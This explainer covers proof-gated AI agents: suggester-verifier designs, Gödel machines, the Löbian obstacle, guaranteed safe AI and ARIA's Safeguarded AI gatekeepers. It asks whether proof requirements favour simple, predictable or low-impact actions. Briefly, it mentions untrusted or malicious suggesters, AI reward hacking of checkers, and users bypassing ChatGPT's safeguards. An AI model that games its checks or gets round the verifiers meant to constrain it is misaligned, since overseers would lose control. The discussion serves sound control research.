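# Whether Proof Requirements Bias Agents Toward Simple, Predictable or Low-Impact Actions

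## How an agent that must prove its actions makes a choice

A proof-gated agent is an AI system designed to depart from its default behaviour only when it has a formal proof that the alternative meets a stated standard. A *suggester*, which may be as powerful and opaque as its builders like, searches for an action and a proof that it meets the standard. A *verifier*, small enough for people to inspect and trust, checks the proof and does nothing else. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes a *default action*, which a rule called the *fallback policy* fixes in advance.

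Most of the theory comes from work on self-modifying AI between 2013 and 2015, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers there mainly wanted to know when an agent could justify rewriting its own code. But the same proof requirement applies to every other action, so the agent won't take even an excellent action unless it finds a proof of the action's merits in time. Opinions differ on how this affects the agent's behaviour. It may make the agent usefully cautious, keep it from taking the best available action, or let through drastic actions whose merits happen to be easy to prove.

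### One decision, step by step

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) sets out the standard model, which has a finite set O of possible observations and a finite set A of possible actions. The agent makes one observation and takes one action, so a policy is a function that assigns an action to each observation. An action includes both what the agent does to the outside world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the internal state it leaves itself in. Rewriting its own code or leaving it unchanged is therefore an action like any other.

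A single decision runs as follows.

1. The agent makes an observation, o.
2. The suggester takes o as its input and returns either an error value or a pair: an action a, and a formal proof of a required statement about a.
3. The verifier checks the proof against the rules of a fixed formal theory, T.
4. If the proof is valid, the agent carries out a. If it is invalid, or if the suggester returned an error, the agent carries out the default action for o.

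Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, wrote this procedure in three lines of pseudocode, but a working version is much harder to build. They were trying to build one, with machine-checked software, for Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can inspect, build, reprogram and destroy one another. By early 2017 they had a design and part of a correctness proof, and they estimated that the rest would take about four person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools. The core arguments about how these agents choose therefore rest on analysis of the design, since there was no finished agent to observe.

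The statement that the suggester must prove is the *target theorem*. In Fallenstein and Soares's model it is an inequality:

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o))

Here o is the agent's latest observation, a is the action the suggester proposes, and π_fb is the fallback policy, so π_fb(o) is the default action for that observation. EU is expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results under the agent's own utility function, weighted by their probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1. The inequality means that the proposed action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The theory T determines what counts as a proof, though it does not appear in the inequality. T is usually ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

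The function EU contains the agent's whole model of its environment, but the agent never has to compute EU. It needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory, from which the suggester can try to prove that one expression is at least as large as another. Such a proof doesn't require certainty about what will happen. For example, a ticket that wins on five faces of a fair die has an unpredictable result, but if a win is worth sufficiently more than the ticket costs, a few lines of arithmetic prove that the ticket is worth buying.

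The case for the design is short. Whatever the suggester does, the agent ends up in one of two positions. Either it took the default action, and so did exactly as well as the default, or it took an action that T proves to be at least as good. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can therefore believe that the agent does no worse in expectation than its fallback policy, however little they trust the suggester. (Fallenstein and Soares propose "do nothing" as a starting default, on the ground that it is unlikely to destroy the world.)

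That guarantee is narrow, though, because the verifier compares the proposed action only with the default. It will pass a mediocre action as readily as an excellent one. Fallenstein and Soares leave the choice of a good action to the suggester. Its builders have reason to hope it will do well, but they do not fully trust it. A suggester with peculiar tendencies could offer any action for which it can find a proof, and the agent would carry it out. A designer can also require proof of a different theorem, for instance that a particular robot survives, and a different set of actions will then pass.

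### Meliorizing, and the Gödel machine before it

Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, calls an agent of this kind a *meliorizing* suggester-verifier agent. It departs from its default only for an option it can prove is better. By contrast, a maximizing agent takes the best of all its options, and a satisficing agent takes any option above a fixed threshold.

An action that exactly ties with the default also passes, so "improvement" is slightly too strong a word. Soares describes the requirement as a proof of *more* expected utility, but the formula in the same report uses ≥, as in the earlier model. The formula therefore allows an action that changes a great deal and gains nothing, which a strict inequality would block.

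Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described an older form of the idea, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. The Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. Its axioms cover the hardware, the initial program, the rewards, and whatever its builders know about the environment. The searcher generates candidate rewrites paired with proofs. When it finds a proof that making a rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the program as it is, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher. A relaxed version replaces the main version's strict inequality with ≥, so the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not lower utility.

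The Gödel machine's default is much more demanding than "do nothing". Leaving the program as it is means continuing to search, and the value of continuing includes every better rewrite that the search might produce later. A proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem shows that rewriting now is better than continuing to search. He therefore claims that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the machine's axioms, utility function and initial searcher. In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy is to remain one. They argue that this makes the target theorem very hard to prove, because the machine would have to reason about what its own proof system might later accept, and it cannot prove that system consistent. A default such as "do nothing" gives the suggester an easier comparison, but success then means much less, because an action can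 be better than doing nothing and still be far worse than what another hour of searching would have found.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* presents a later system that shares the Gödel machine's name but does not require proofs. The software modifies its own code, keeps an archive of the resulting variants, and judges them by their performance on coding tasks, including the benchmark SWE-bench. Such an agent has no provable set, so the filter discussed here does not apply to it.

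Schmidhuber acknowledged that even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove from its axioms. A realistic machine must also ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory.

### What the filter favours

The *proof budget*, B, is the length of the longest proof that the suggester can find, or that the verifier will read. The *provable set* contains the actions for which the suggester can find a proof of the target theorem within that budget. The agent can choose only an action in the provable set or the default.

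Suppose, to keep matters simple, that the suggester always finds the shortest proof there is. The provable set then contains every action whose shortest proof runs to at most B lines. Compare it with the larger set of *acceptable* actions, meaning all those that really are at least as good as the default, provably or not. For any trait X that an action may have:

(share of X in the provable set) ÷ (share of X among acceptable actions) = (chance that an acceptable action with X has a proof within B) ÷ (chance that any acceptable action has one)

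This is Bayes' rule applied to proof lengths, and it holds for any X. A trait is over-represented among the actions open to the agent if acceptable actions with that trait are more likely than acceptable actions in general to have proofs short enough for the budget, and under-represented if they are less likely to. Which traits are affected, and in which direction, depends on the target theorem, the axioms, and the world the agent has to reason about.

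A proof's length is only a proxy for how hard it is to find. If a searcher lists every proof in order of size, the time it takes to find a proof grows exponentially with that proof's size. Schmidhuber's machine avoids this by running small programs that write proofs. In his example, a program's share of the search time shrinks exponentially with the program's length. A very short program may write a long but repetitive proof, so the machine may find that proof early. This kind of search favours actions whose proofs can be written by short programs, even if the proofs themselves are long.

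A trait can also be common in the provable set but rare in the agent's actions, because the suggester still has to choose from that set. The older literature contains two ways of choosing. The Gödel machine acts on the first proof of its target theorem that it finds in time to use. AIXI(t,l), a time-limited version of Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an optimal agent, works through every proof up to a set length before it acts. As Schmidhuber describes it, AIXI(t,l) keeps only the programs that provably predict a correct lower bound on their own expected reward, and at each step it follows the one with the highest prediction. With the same provable set, the two designs can behave quite differently.

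### Three traits that are easy to confuse

People who expect proof requirements to make agents cautious tend to have simplicity, predictability or low impact in mind, and these three traits are easy to confuse.

A *simple* action can be described briefly, as a few steps or one instruction repeated many times. A *predictable* action is one whose outcome someone could work out in advance with little uncertainty. A *low-impact* action changes the world little compared with a stated baseline, such as the agent doing nothing.

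An action can have any two of the properties simple, predictable and low-impact without having the third. Pressing a button to demolish an empty tower is simple and predictable, but it has a large impact. Pruning a single rose bush according to a forty-page chart is predictable and changes almost nothing, but the plan is complicated. Buying the die ticket is simple and low-impact, but its result is unpredictable.

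Simplicity, predictability and low impact are each different from having a short proof. The die ticket has a short proof but an unpredictable result. In Schmidhuber's more practical example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worth the trivial time the change takes, without working out the utility of either option. The proof only has to establish which option has the higher utility, and sometimes that is obvious even when little else about them is known.

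Schmidhuber remarks that limited rewrites may often be easier to prove useful than total ones, which is the closest the early work comes to a claim about which actions have short proofs. In his example, an agent finds its fridge empty at 8:00 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to plan the best route, but it should be able to prove that a small change of policy, setting off now, is better than going hungry. It can leave tomorrow's plans unchanged.

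The example is persuasive up to a point, but it conflates simplicity, predictability and low impact. The rewrite is limited in that it changes little of the agent's program, which is closest to simplicity. The proof is easy because the consequences lie in the near future, which is a matter of predictability. The trip also happens to have a small effect on the world, but a one-line change to a program could equally lead a machine to do something with an immense effect. Schmidhuber also mentions environments where reward comes from repeating one action forever, and where the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. That rewrite is almost total, yet it is hard to see why its proof should be long in such a simple environment. His "often" is a reasonable guess about many cases, and he does not offer it as a theorem.

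### A garden with five options

An invented example helps keep the three traits apart. An agent looks after a public garden, and its expected utility is the share of plants it expects to be healthy at the end of the season. Its target theorem is the inequality above, and its default action is to do nothing. It has five options.

| Action | Expected utility | Shortest proof | Share of garden altered |
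|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (default) | 0.50 | none needed | 0% |
| Water the dry beds | 0.55 | 200 lines | 5% |
| Pave the garden and keep the plants in pots | 0.60 | 300 lines | 95% |
| Release ladybirds | 0.70 | 8,000 lines | 1% |
| Replant while visitors walk about | 0.90 | 40,000 lines | 40% |

The numbers are illustrative, not measured, and different numbers would give a different result. They roughly reflect how much each proof has to cover. A proof about watering has to deal with soil, water and a few beds. A proof about paving can be nearly as short, because a paved garden has no weeds or burrowing animals and each plant is in its own measured pot. Ladybirds can fly away, so a proof that enough of them will stay and eat the aphids has to cover a great many possibilities. A proof about replanting among visitors has to cover how people might behave.

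All four alternatives are better than doing nothing, so all four are acceptable. With a budget of 1,000 lines, the provable set contains only watering and paving. If those two count as the predictable actions, the proof requirement favours predictability in this garden, raising the share of predictable actions from half of the acceptable set to all of the provable set. The share of simple actions also rises, from three in four to all, if replanting is the only plan that takes long to describe. The requirement does not favour low-impact actions, if low impact means altering at most 5% of the garden. Two of the four acceptable actions (watering and the ladybirds) are low-impact by that definition, as is one of the two provable actions.

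The choice of action depends on how the suggester selects a proof. If it offers the best provable action, it will offer paving, at 0.60 against 0.55 for watering. The verifier will accept this because the proof is valid and the utility function does not count the loss of 95% of the garden. If the suggester offers the first proof it finds, it may well choose watering, since a search in order of length reaches the 200-line proof for watering before the 300-line proof for paving. A search that happened to try paving first would lead the agent to pave instead.

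The suggester that picks the best action must also rank the provable actions, and the target theorem does not supply that ranking. Proofs that watering and paving are each at least as good as doing nothing don't show which of the two is better. The suggester must either prove a further inequality or rely on its own estimates, and the verifier checks neither. If those estimates are wrong, the agent still does no worse than its default, but it may take the worse of the two actions.

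A Gödel machine in the same garden would face a stricter test. Before watering the beds, it would have to prove that watering now is better than continuing to search. Unless delay would harm plants, no such proof exists, because a little more searching would turn up paving, so the machine keeps searching. The plain suggester-verifier agent only has to prove that an action is better than leaving the garden untended. Within 1,000 lines, it can prove this for watering or paving but not for releasing the ladybirds, which would leave more plants healthy than either and disturb 1% of the ground.

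## The view that a proof requirement makes an agent usefully cautious

The case for caution starts from what the agent does when no proof is found, which is to follow a fallback policy. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote of building an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive", and Fallenstein and Soares assign each half of the phrase to a different part of their design. The suggester is meant to make the AI probably beneficial. The verifier and the fallback policy are meant to make it almost certainly not destructive, since even people who can't write a policy that solves the world's most pressing problems can write "do nothing".

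Under this division of labour, the agent loses the benefit of a good action when the suggester fails to find a proof for it, but loses nothing when the suggester proposes a harmful action, as long as the theory and the agent's model of the world are correct.

A hypothetical example shows when this caution is useful. Suppose that 99 of every 100 proposals each gain one unit over the default, and that the hundredth is a disaster that loses L units. An agent that carries out every proposal gains 99 − L units per hundred. A proof-gated agent that finds proofs for only a tenth of the good proposals gains 9.9 units and never suffers the disaster, so it does better whenever L is greater than 89.1. An agent that recommends films would do worse with the proof requirement, because its mistakes do little harm. An agent whose worst mistake is thousands of times larger than its typical success would do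 better, even though it gives up nine good proposals in ten. The argument also requires a safe default, and doing nothing is not safe for a car on a motorway.

In a thought experiment that supports the same conclusion, the suggester is a group of untrusted humans who live inside a virtual world and supply the agent with actions and proofs. The agent checks only the proofs, so it does not need to know whether these people are wise or well-meaning. Even if they are confused or malicious, they cannot make the agent do worse than the default.

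Humans are a good stand-in for a powerful AI component because nobody can certify a person's motives by inspecting their brain. The argument works only if the humans in the virtual world can affect anything outside it solely by submitting actions and proofs. If they could bribe the verifier's operator, for example, they wouldn't need a proof. "No worse than the default" means no worse by the measure in the target theorem.

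### The burden of proof

The argument so far treats all harmful proposals alike, but a further argument predicts which proposals a proof requirement will stop. To prove the target theorem for a plan, the suggester has to derive the plan's consequences from the agent's description of the world. It can't complete the derivation where that description lacks detail. Plans that fail for lack of a proof will therefore tend to rely on poorly understood parts of the world, and many disasters involve such parts. If this is right, the requirement blocks a large share of disasters without anyone listing them in advance.

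Engineering history gives this view some support. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper by 17 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. The paper argues that developers of sufficiently capable or risky AI should have to show that their systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. It argues that tests alone are not enough, because testers may miss a serious fault. For example, evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

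If builders in the 1870s had needed a proof that a bridge would stand before building it, they would have avoided most of the collapses, but they probably also wouldn't have built most of the bridges that stood.

The burden-of-proof argument has a gap, though. Ignorance doesn't always get in the way of a proof. Suppose that the gardening agent could release a beetle that nobody has studied. If the beetle eats aphids, 80% of the plants will be healthy at the end of the season. If it eats the plants, 10% will be. Doing nothing scores 0.50, as before. Now compare two models of the same beetle:

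- One model assigns a 10% chance to the bad outcome. The expected utility of releasing the beetle is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.73, and the proof takes a few lines.
- The other model allows the chance of the bad outcome to be anything from 0% to 60%, and the proof must hold across the whole range. At 60%, expected utility is only 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.38. No proof exists, and the agent leaves the beetle in its box.

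Nobody knows any more about the beetle in the first case than in the second. The agent is cautious only if its model represents ignorance in a form that can prevent a proof. Fallenstein and Soares's agents express uncertainty as a single probability distribution over environments, so a confident guess about something obscure can allow a proof to succeed.

Dalrymple and colleagues try to close this gap by requiring the model to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, expressed as probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, for which nobody has a trustworthy probability. They also want the model to cover every future effect that bears on safety and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possible outcomes. They doubt, for example, that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand, so they propose listing possible behaviours and requiring the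 proof to hold for each one. A robot replanting a flower bed would then have to keep clear of every path a visitor might take. It would be cautious because its model is deliberately pessimistic.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the British programme

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of designs with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a guarantee that the system, or its output, satisfies the specification according to the world model. The AI itself may remain uninterpretable. This modern proposal resembles the suggester-verifier agent, but differs in what the verifier must establish and in what counts as establishing it.

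The older target theorem compares benefits, whereas a safety specification usually limits harm, so a useless action can satisfy the specification. The guarantee may also be weaker than a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a human can read and check the whole proof), and regard levels 8 and above as strong. Level 8 includes automated testing with a known bound on how much of the system's state space remains untested, so some guaranteed safe systems would not be proof-gated agents in the strict sense.

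The default also changes, from doing nothing to doing something simple that people have already shown to be safe. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the proposed design includes a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. In the driving example, the main system must satisfy a full rulebook in specified traffic scenarios, and monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If those assumptions fail, a backup takes over, with a smaller set of safety requirements and weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

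DNA synthesis is a clearer case of the burden of proof. A "bioengineering agent" would have to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use lies below a conservative bound. If nobody could establish the bound for an unfamiliar sequence, the safe response would be to refuse it, even if it were harmless. But the proposed applications also include an AI that would devise geoengineering schemes to stabilise the climate while protecting ecosystems, and few actions would have a larger impact. The guarantee is meant to ensure that the AI acts only with good assurance of safety, which does not restrict it to small-scale actions.

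Two of the co-authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, had earlier made a bolder claim. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that building artificial general intelligence to provably satisfy human requirements is the only path that guarantees it will be safe and under control. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so people can demand a safety proof for each recommended action, even from an inscrutable system. They distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which humanity has extremely high confidence that it is safe. An AI without proofs might do no harm, but people would have much less reason to rely on that. Dalrymple and colleagues are more guarded, favouring a portfolio of methods and allowing that researchers might instead extract an understandable policy from a black-box system and prove guarantees about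 that policy directly.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original plan, in which researchers would use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that kept other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. The programme's leaders hoped successful demonstrations would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

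ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has since changed course. According to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency cancelled a strand of work on specialised machine-learning systems because frontier models were improving so fast. David "davidad" Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected many of the needed abilities to arrive anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, his successor, Ammann, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents produce formally verified software, hardware and models, and on making society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical processes. It is putting £22m of the programme's £59m into eight cybersecurity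 projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The stated reasons for these decisions are the pace of AI progress and the poor prospects for agreement, so the decisions do not count against the argument for caution. However, the argument still lacks a large practical test as a result, such as a powerful AI running part of a power grid behind a gatekeeper. Smaller projects on physical systems are continuing to their scheduled end. The revised thesis also keeps the comparison with doing nothing. Ammann mentions a specification that would cap the chance of harm relative to that baseline.

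### When the theory or the model is wrong

A test suite covers only the cases in it, while a proof covers every case that the theory and the world model describe, but none outside them. Dalrymple told ARIA that the broader coverage makes a proof checker much harder for an AI to "reward hack", meaning to score well without doing what the designers wanted.

If the theory is inconsistent, it proves every statement, and the verifier will pass every action. Fallenstein and Soares show how a reasonable-looking addition can cause this. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. Its default is to press the button now. Its designers add an axiom under which anything the theory proves is true, so that the agent can trust its own future reasoning. The agent can now prove that waiting is fine, because its future self will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press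 it eventually. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. The added axiom lets the theory prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, any theory of this kind that does so is inconsistent. With ordinary set theory, ZFC, the argument for waiting fails and the agent presses the button. In that case the lack of a proof keeps the agent from waiting forever, as the cautious view predicts. Mathematicians generally assume that ZFC is consistent, so a designer who sticks to it has little reason to worry about inconsistency.

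The world model is much harder to secure. Fallenstein and Soares themselves think formal logic suits reasoning about an AI's source code but is not a good tool for reasoning about the physical environment. Goertzel is more sceptical. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his doubt that provably safe general AI is feasible at all, since a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. He suspects that safety proofs would be possible only for imaginary designs that need an impractical amount of computing power.

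This objection is more serious than the complaint that models are incomplete. An acknowledged gap in a model leads to a refusal, but an unnoticed error can lead to an approval with a valid proof. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Ammann, however, points to a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified components withstood sustained attack by testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. Software is still a favourable case, because people designed most of what the model has to describe.

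In defense of proof requirements, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physical theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can forbid the system to leave them. This explicit rule would confine the agent to familiar physical conditions. They concede that even perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, which depends on facts about human cells that people must learn from data.

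They reply first to the broader charge that the world is too complex to model by saying that the guarantee can account for doubts about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, that is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Because this figure falls as deployments get longer, they suggest shutting a system down or moving it to a safe mode after a fixed period unless it passes verification again. The formula still requires a value for ε, which the proof can't provide.

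They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is persuasive for the parts of the world that such plans depend on, but less so for side effects. An AI could be very good at building dams but poor at predicting their effects on fish, which a safety specification may have to cover. An accurate model inside an AI also isn't necessarily one that people can read and check.

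Finally, they reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to prefer the method to one with hidden assumptions, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. Ammann accepts that as proof search grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the British programme therefore aims to help people audit both.

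Another safeguard operates after the proof has passed. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by the approach's defenders, proposes checking incoming observations against the world model while the system runs. If they disagree, the system shuts down or hands over to its backup. The agent then returns to its default when observations contradict its model, as well as when it lacks a proof. This works well for errors that show up early and do damage slowly. For example, a car can slow down when the road proves more slippery than the model predicted. But if a faulty model had let the gardening agent release the beetle, the beetles could already be breeding in the garden next door by the time the agent counted fewer healthy plants than it expected.

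## The view that it pushes an agent away from the best action

The case for caution measures a proof-gated agent against its default. Critics measure it against the best action it could have taken. For an observation o, the *loss* is

loss(o) = EU(o, a*) − EU(o, a)

where a* is the action with the highest expected utility of all those open to the agent, provable or not, and a is the action it takes. In the garden, a* is replanting while visitors walk about, which is worth 0.90. With a budget of 1,000 lines, the best the agent can do is pave the garden, which is worth 0.60, so the loss is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

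If the suggester stops at the first proof it finds and the agent waters the dry beds, the loss is 0.35. Of that, 0.30 comes from the proof budget, which puts the better actions out of reach. The other 0.05 arises because the suggester passed over a better action it could have proved. A better suggester would recover the 0.05, but recovering any of the 0.30 requires a larger proof budget or a way to shorten the proofs. A budget of 8,000 lines would cut the loss to 0.20, and 40,000 lines would remove it.

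If the theory is sound, the agent never does worse than its default, so the most it can lose from a proof requirement is the gap between the default and the best action, which is 0.40 in the garden. That loss is small when the default is already good, but it can be very large when the default is "do nothing".

### Why the losses don't average out

The loss would be smaller if proofs failed independently. Suppose an agent has ten actions that are all close to the best, and each has a 30% chance of a proof within the budget. If those chances are independent, at least one action has a proof 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and in those cases the agent loses almost nothing. But if all ten actions depend on something that the agent's axioms describe poorly, the proofs succeed or fail together, and 70% of the time the agent can use none of the actions.

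Critics have reason to expect a proof requirement to rule out many good actions at once. Many good actions depend on how other people respond. Talking to strikers is often the best way to end a strike, but nobody has axioms from which to derive what they will say. Some actions suit situations that the people who wrote the axioms did not foresee. Others leave decisions for later. A surgeon may operate without knowing exactly what she will find, because she expects to deal with it well. To prove that operating is better than leaving the patient alone, she would have to prove that her later decisions will be good before she has seen the facts they depend on.

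This is only a tendency. Boiling the drinking water during a cholera outbreak may be both the best action and easy to justify. An uncertain outcome also doesn't prevent a proof if the expected gain is clear, as in the die ticket example.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the actions are changes to a program, a proof requirement unavoidably rules out some genuine improvements. In its example, a program scores 1 if it halts on a particular input and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A program that runs forever scores 0, so replacing it with one that outputs 1 is an improvement. To certify the improvement, a proof checker needs a proof that the old program doesn't score 1, which here means proving that it never halts. By working through all possible proofs, a computer could list every improvement that a given proof system certifies, but no computer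 can list every genuine improvement, because no procedure can confirm every case in which a program runs forever. Any sound proof checker therefore misses infinitely many genuine improvements, however large its proof budget.

Their example relies on a strict inequality. A gate that accepts ties could approve any program that provably outputs 1, since no program scores higher. But the problem returns if the score counts successes on two tasks. A replacement that succeeds on one task is at least as good as the old program only if the old program fails at least one, and if the old program runs forever, there may be no proof that it fails.

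The theorem doesn't show that the missed improvements are valuable. Moser and colleagues also show that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision, whether or not it uses proofs, can accept every improvement and nothing else. A sound proof checker errs only by rejecting good changes, while a test suite can also accept bad ones.

### Provably better than nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff give an example in their 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which began much of this work. An asteroid threatens the Earth's 7 billion people. A meliorizing agent needs only a plan that is provably better than its default. If the default saves nobody, a plan that saves 1,000 people qualifies, and the agent may settle for it.

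The target theorem sets a minimum standard, which falls as the default gets worse. If the default lets everybody die, almost any rescue meets it. A proof of improvement is therefore weakest as evidence of a good choice in an emergency, when the difference between a good plan and a poor one may be largest.

Designers could raise the standard that a plan must beat as the search goes on. Once the suggester has proved that a plan saves 1,000 people, the agent could make that plan its new default and demand a better one, repeating this until it has to act. It would then no longer lose out by stopping early, but it still couldn't use a plan that the suggester couldn't prove was better. If deflecting the asteroid requires forty governments to cooperate, and the suggester can't prove that they will, the agent may still end up digging a shelter for 1,000 people.

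### Why an agent cannot vouch for its successor

Self-modification is the clearest case, because an agent may be unable to justify a rewrite that any engineer would approve. Suppose the gardening agent could install a faster suggester that finds proofs of 40,000 lines instead of 1,000, and change nothing else. It could then replant and gain 0.30 every season. The engineer would argue, as for the original design, that the new agent takes either the same default action as before or one that the theory T proves to be at least as good, and that whatever T proves is true.

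The agent can prove the first part of this by inspecting the new code, but it can't prove that whatever T proves is true. By Löb's theorem (1955), a theory of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. So T can't prove that all its proofs are sound unless it is inconsistent, in which case the proof is worthless. An agent that reasons in T therefore can't use the engineer's argument to approve a successor that also reasons in T, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

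The agent could still approve its successor's proofs one at a time, but it would have to find or read them in advance. The faster suggester was meant to find proofs that the agent can't.

The obstacle also affects plans that involve no rewriting. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent that leaves its code unchanged has still chosen a successor identical to itself. It can't give a general proof that its later choices will be sound, so it has trouble justifying any plan whose value depends on them. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a related problem. An agent may have a short proof that an action's merits are provable, while the proof of the merits themselves is astronomically long. The agent then knows that the long proof exists but can't act until it has worked through it.

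Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a way round the obstacle, which is to give each agent a stronger theory than its successor's. T0 is ZFC, T1 is T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 does the same for T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can trust a successor that uses T6, which can trust one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the agent is down to T0, and it can't justify an eighth by the same argument. Starting with a stronger theory only delays this. An agent that started at T1,000,000 and rewrote itself once a second would run out of theories in under twelve days. Each rewrite also leaves the agent reasoning in a weaker theory, which is an odd result for self-improvement.

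Weaver suggests letting the second agent search for proofs and report its results, while only the first agent acts in the world. The first agent then needs a way to act on a report without rereading the whole proof. Weaver adds the term *assertible* to its language, meaning roughly that a statement has a perfect justification. The enlarged system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but not that they are all true, so it avoids Löb's theorem. Under a further rule, if a statement licenses an action, so does the claim that the statement is assertible. Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, the enlarged one never labels a false statement of arithmetic assertible.

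This would let the gardening agent use a faster suggester as an assistant, as long as the old agent still made the decisions. A machine that modifies itself could put part of its code off limits. This wouldn't help when the successor has to act alone, like a space probe too far away to wait for permission. For such cases, Weaver offers a second construction, an endless chain of agents. Each agent seems to follow a slightly stricter rule than the one before, and the rules can tighten forever because they depend on numbers that have no definite value. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and thinks a standard solution is unlikely.

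### Later work on self-trust

A 2013 result by Fallenstein reverses the order of the theories. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each can trust the *next* one on statements that something holds for every number, where a computer can check any single case. If the environment is computable, "For every t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t" is such a statement. An agent that uses this sequence moves up through the theories instead of down, and never runs out of rewrites.

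Expected utility doesn't seem to fit the restricted form, because it may depend on an unlimited future. Fallenstein and Soares make it fit by dividing utility into an amount for each future time step t, between 0 and 1, and multiplying each amount by a discount factor γₜ. The factors add up to a finite total. The target theorem becomes a claim about all whole numbers N and M:

Σ(t ≤ N) γₜ · EU(o, a, t) + Σ(t > N) γₜ ≥ Σ(t ≤ M) γₜ · EU(o, π_fb(o), t)

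The first sum is the proposed action's utility up to step N, and the second is the most it could add after that. The right-hand side is the default's utility up to step M. If the proposed action were worse than the default, the inequality would fail for some finite N and M. Each case is a finite calculation, as long as the utilities, the discount factors and their total are all computable rational numbers. The agent can therefore trust a successor's proofs of this theorem, but it can't trust proofs of every kind of claim in the same way. For example, the goal in the procrastination paradox, "Someone will press the button eventually", doesn't have the right form, because checking a finite number of steps can't show that it's false.

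*Working through a small tiling result*, a forum post, tries a different change on a toy problem. A program and all its later successors must take chocolate whenever it is offered. If the program accepts only successors that it can prove will keep this up forever, it can't accept even an exact copy of itself. The post relaxes the rule so that a successor passes if it provably takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that have a proof of the same kind. The program can then accept its copy, because the copy's code visibly requires such proofs. But it still rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists, and the post's author expects the method to be brittle.

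*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the proof requirement and studies agents that maximize expected utility and hold probabilistic beliefs about their own later choices. Löb's theorem does not apply to such beliefs. In the paper's most realistic result, an agent knows the rule by which its later self will decide but not what it will decide, and it still sees no advantage in overriding that self. The result shows that an agent may have no motive to rewrite itself, but it doesn't justify more rewriting. It also helps with the surgeon's problem, because an agent that trusts its later choices can adopt a plan that leaves decisions open.

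Demski and colleagues call their results sketches, and their assumptions are strong. For example, the agent must know how good its later choice will be before it knows the choice, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They also assume that each self-modification can change only one later response. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also relaxes the proof requirement, requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

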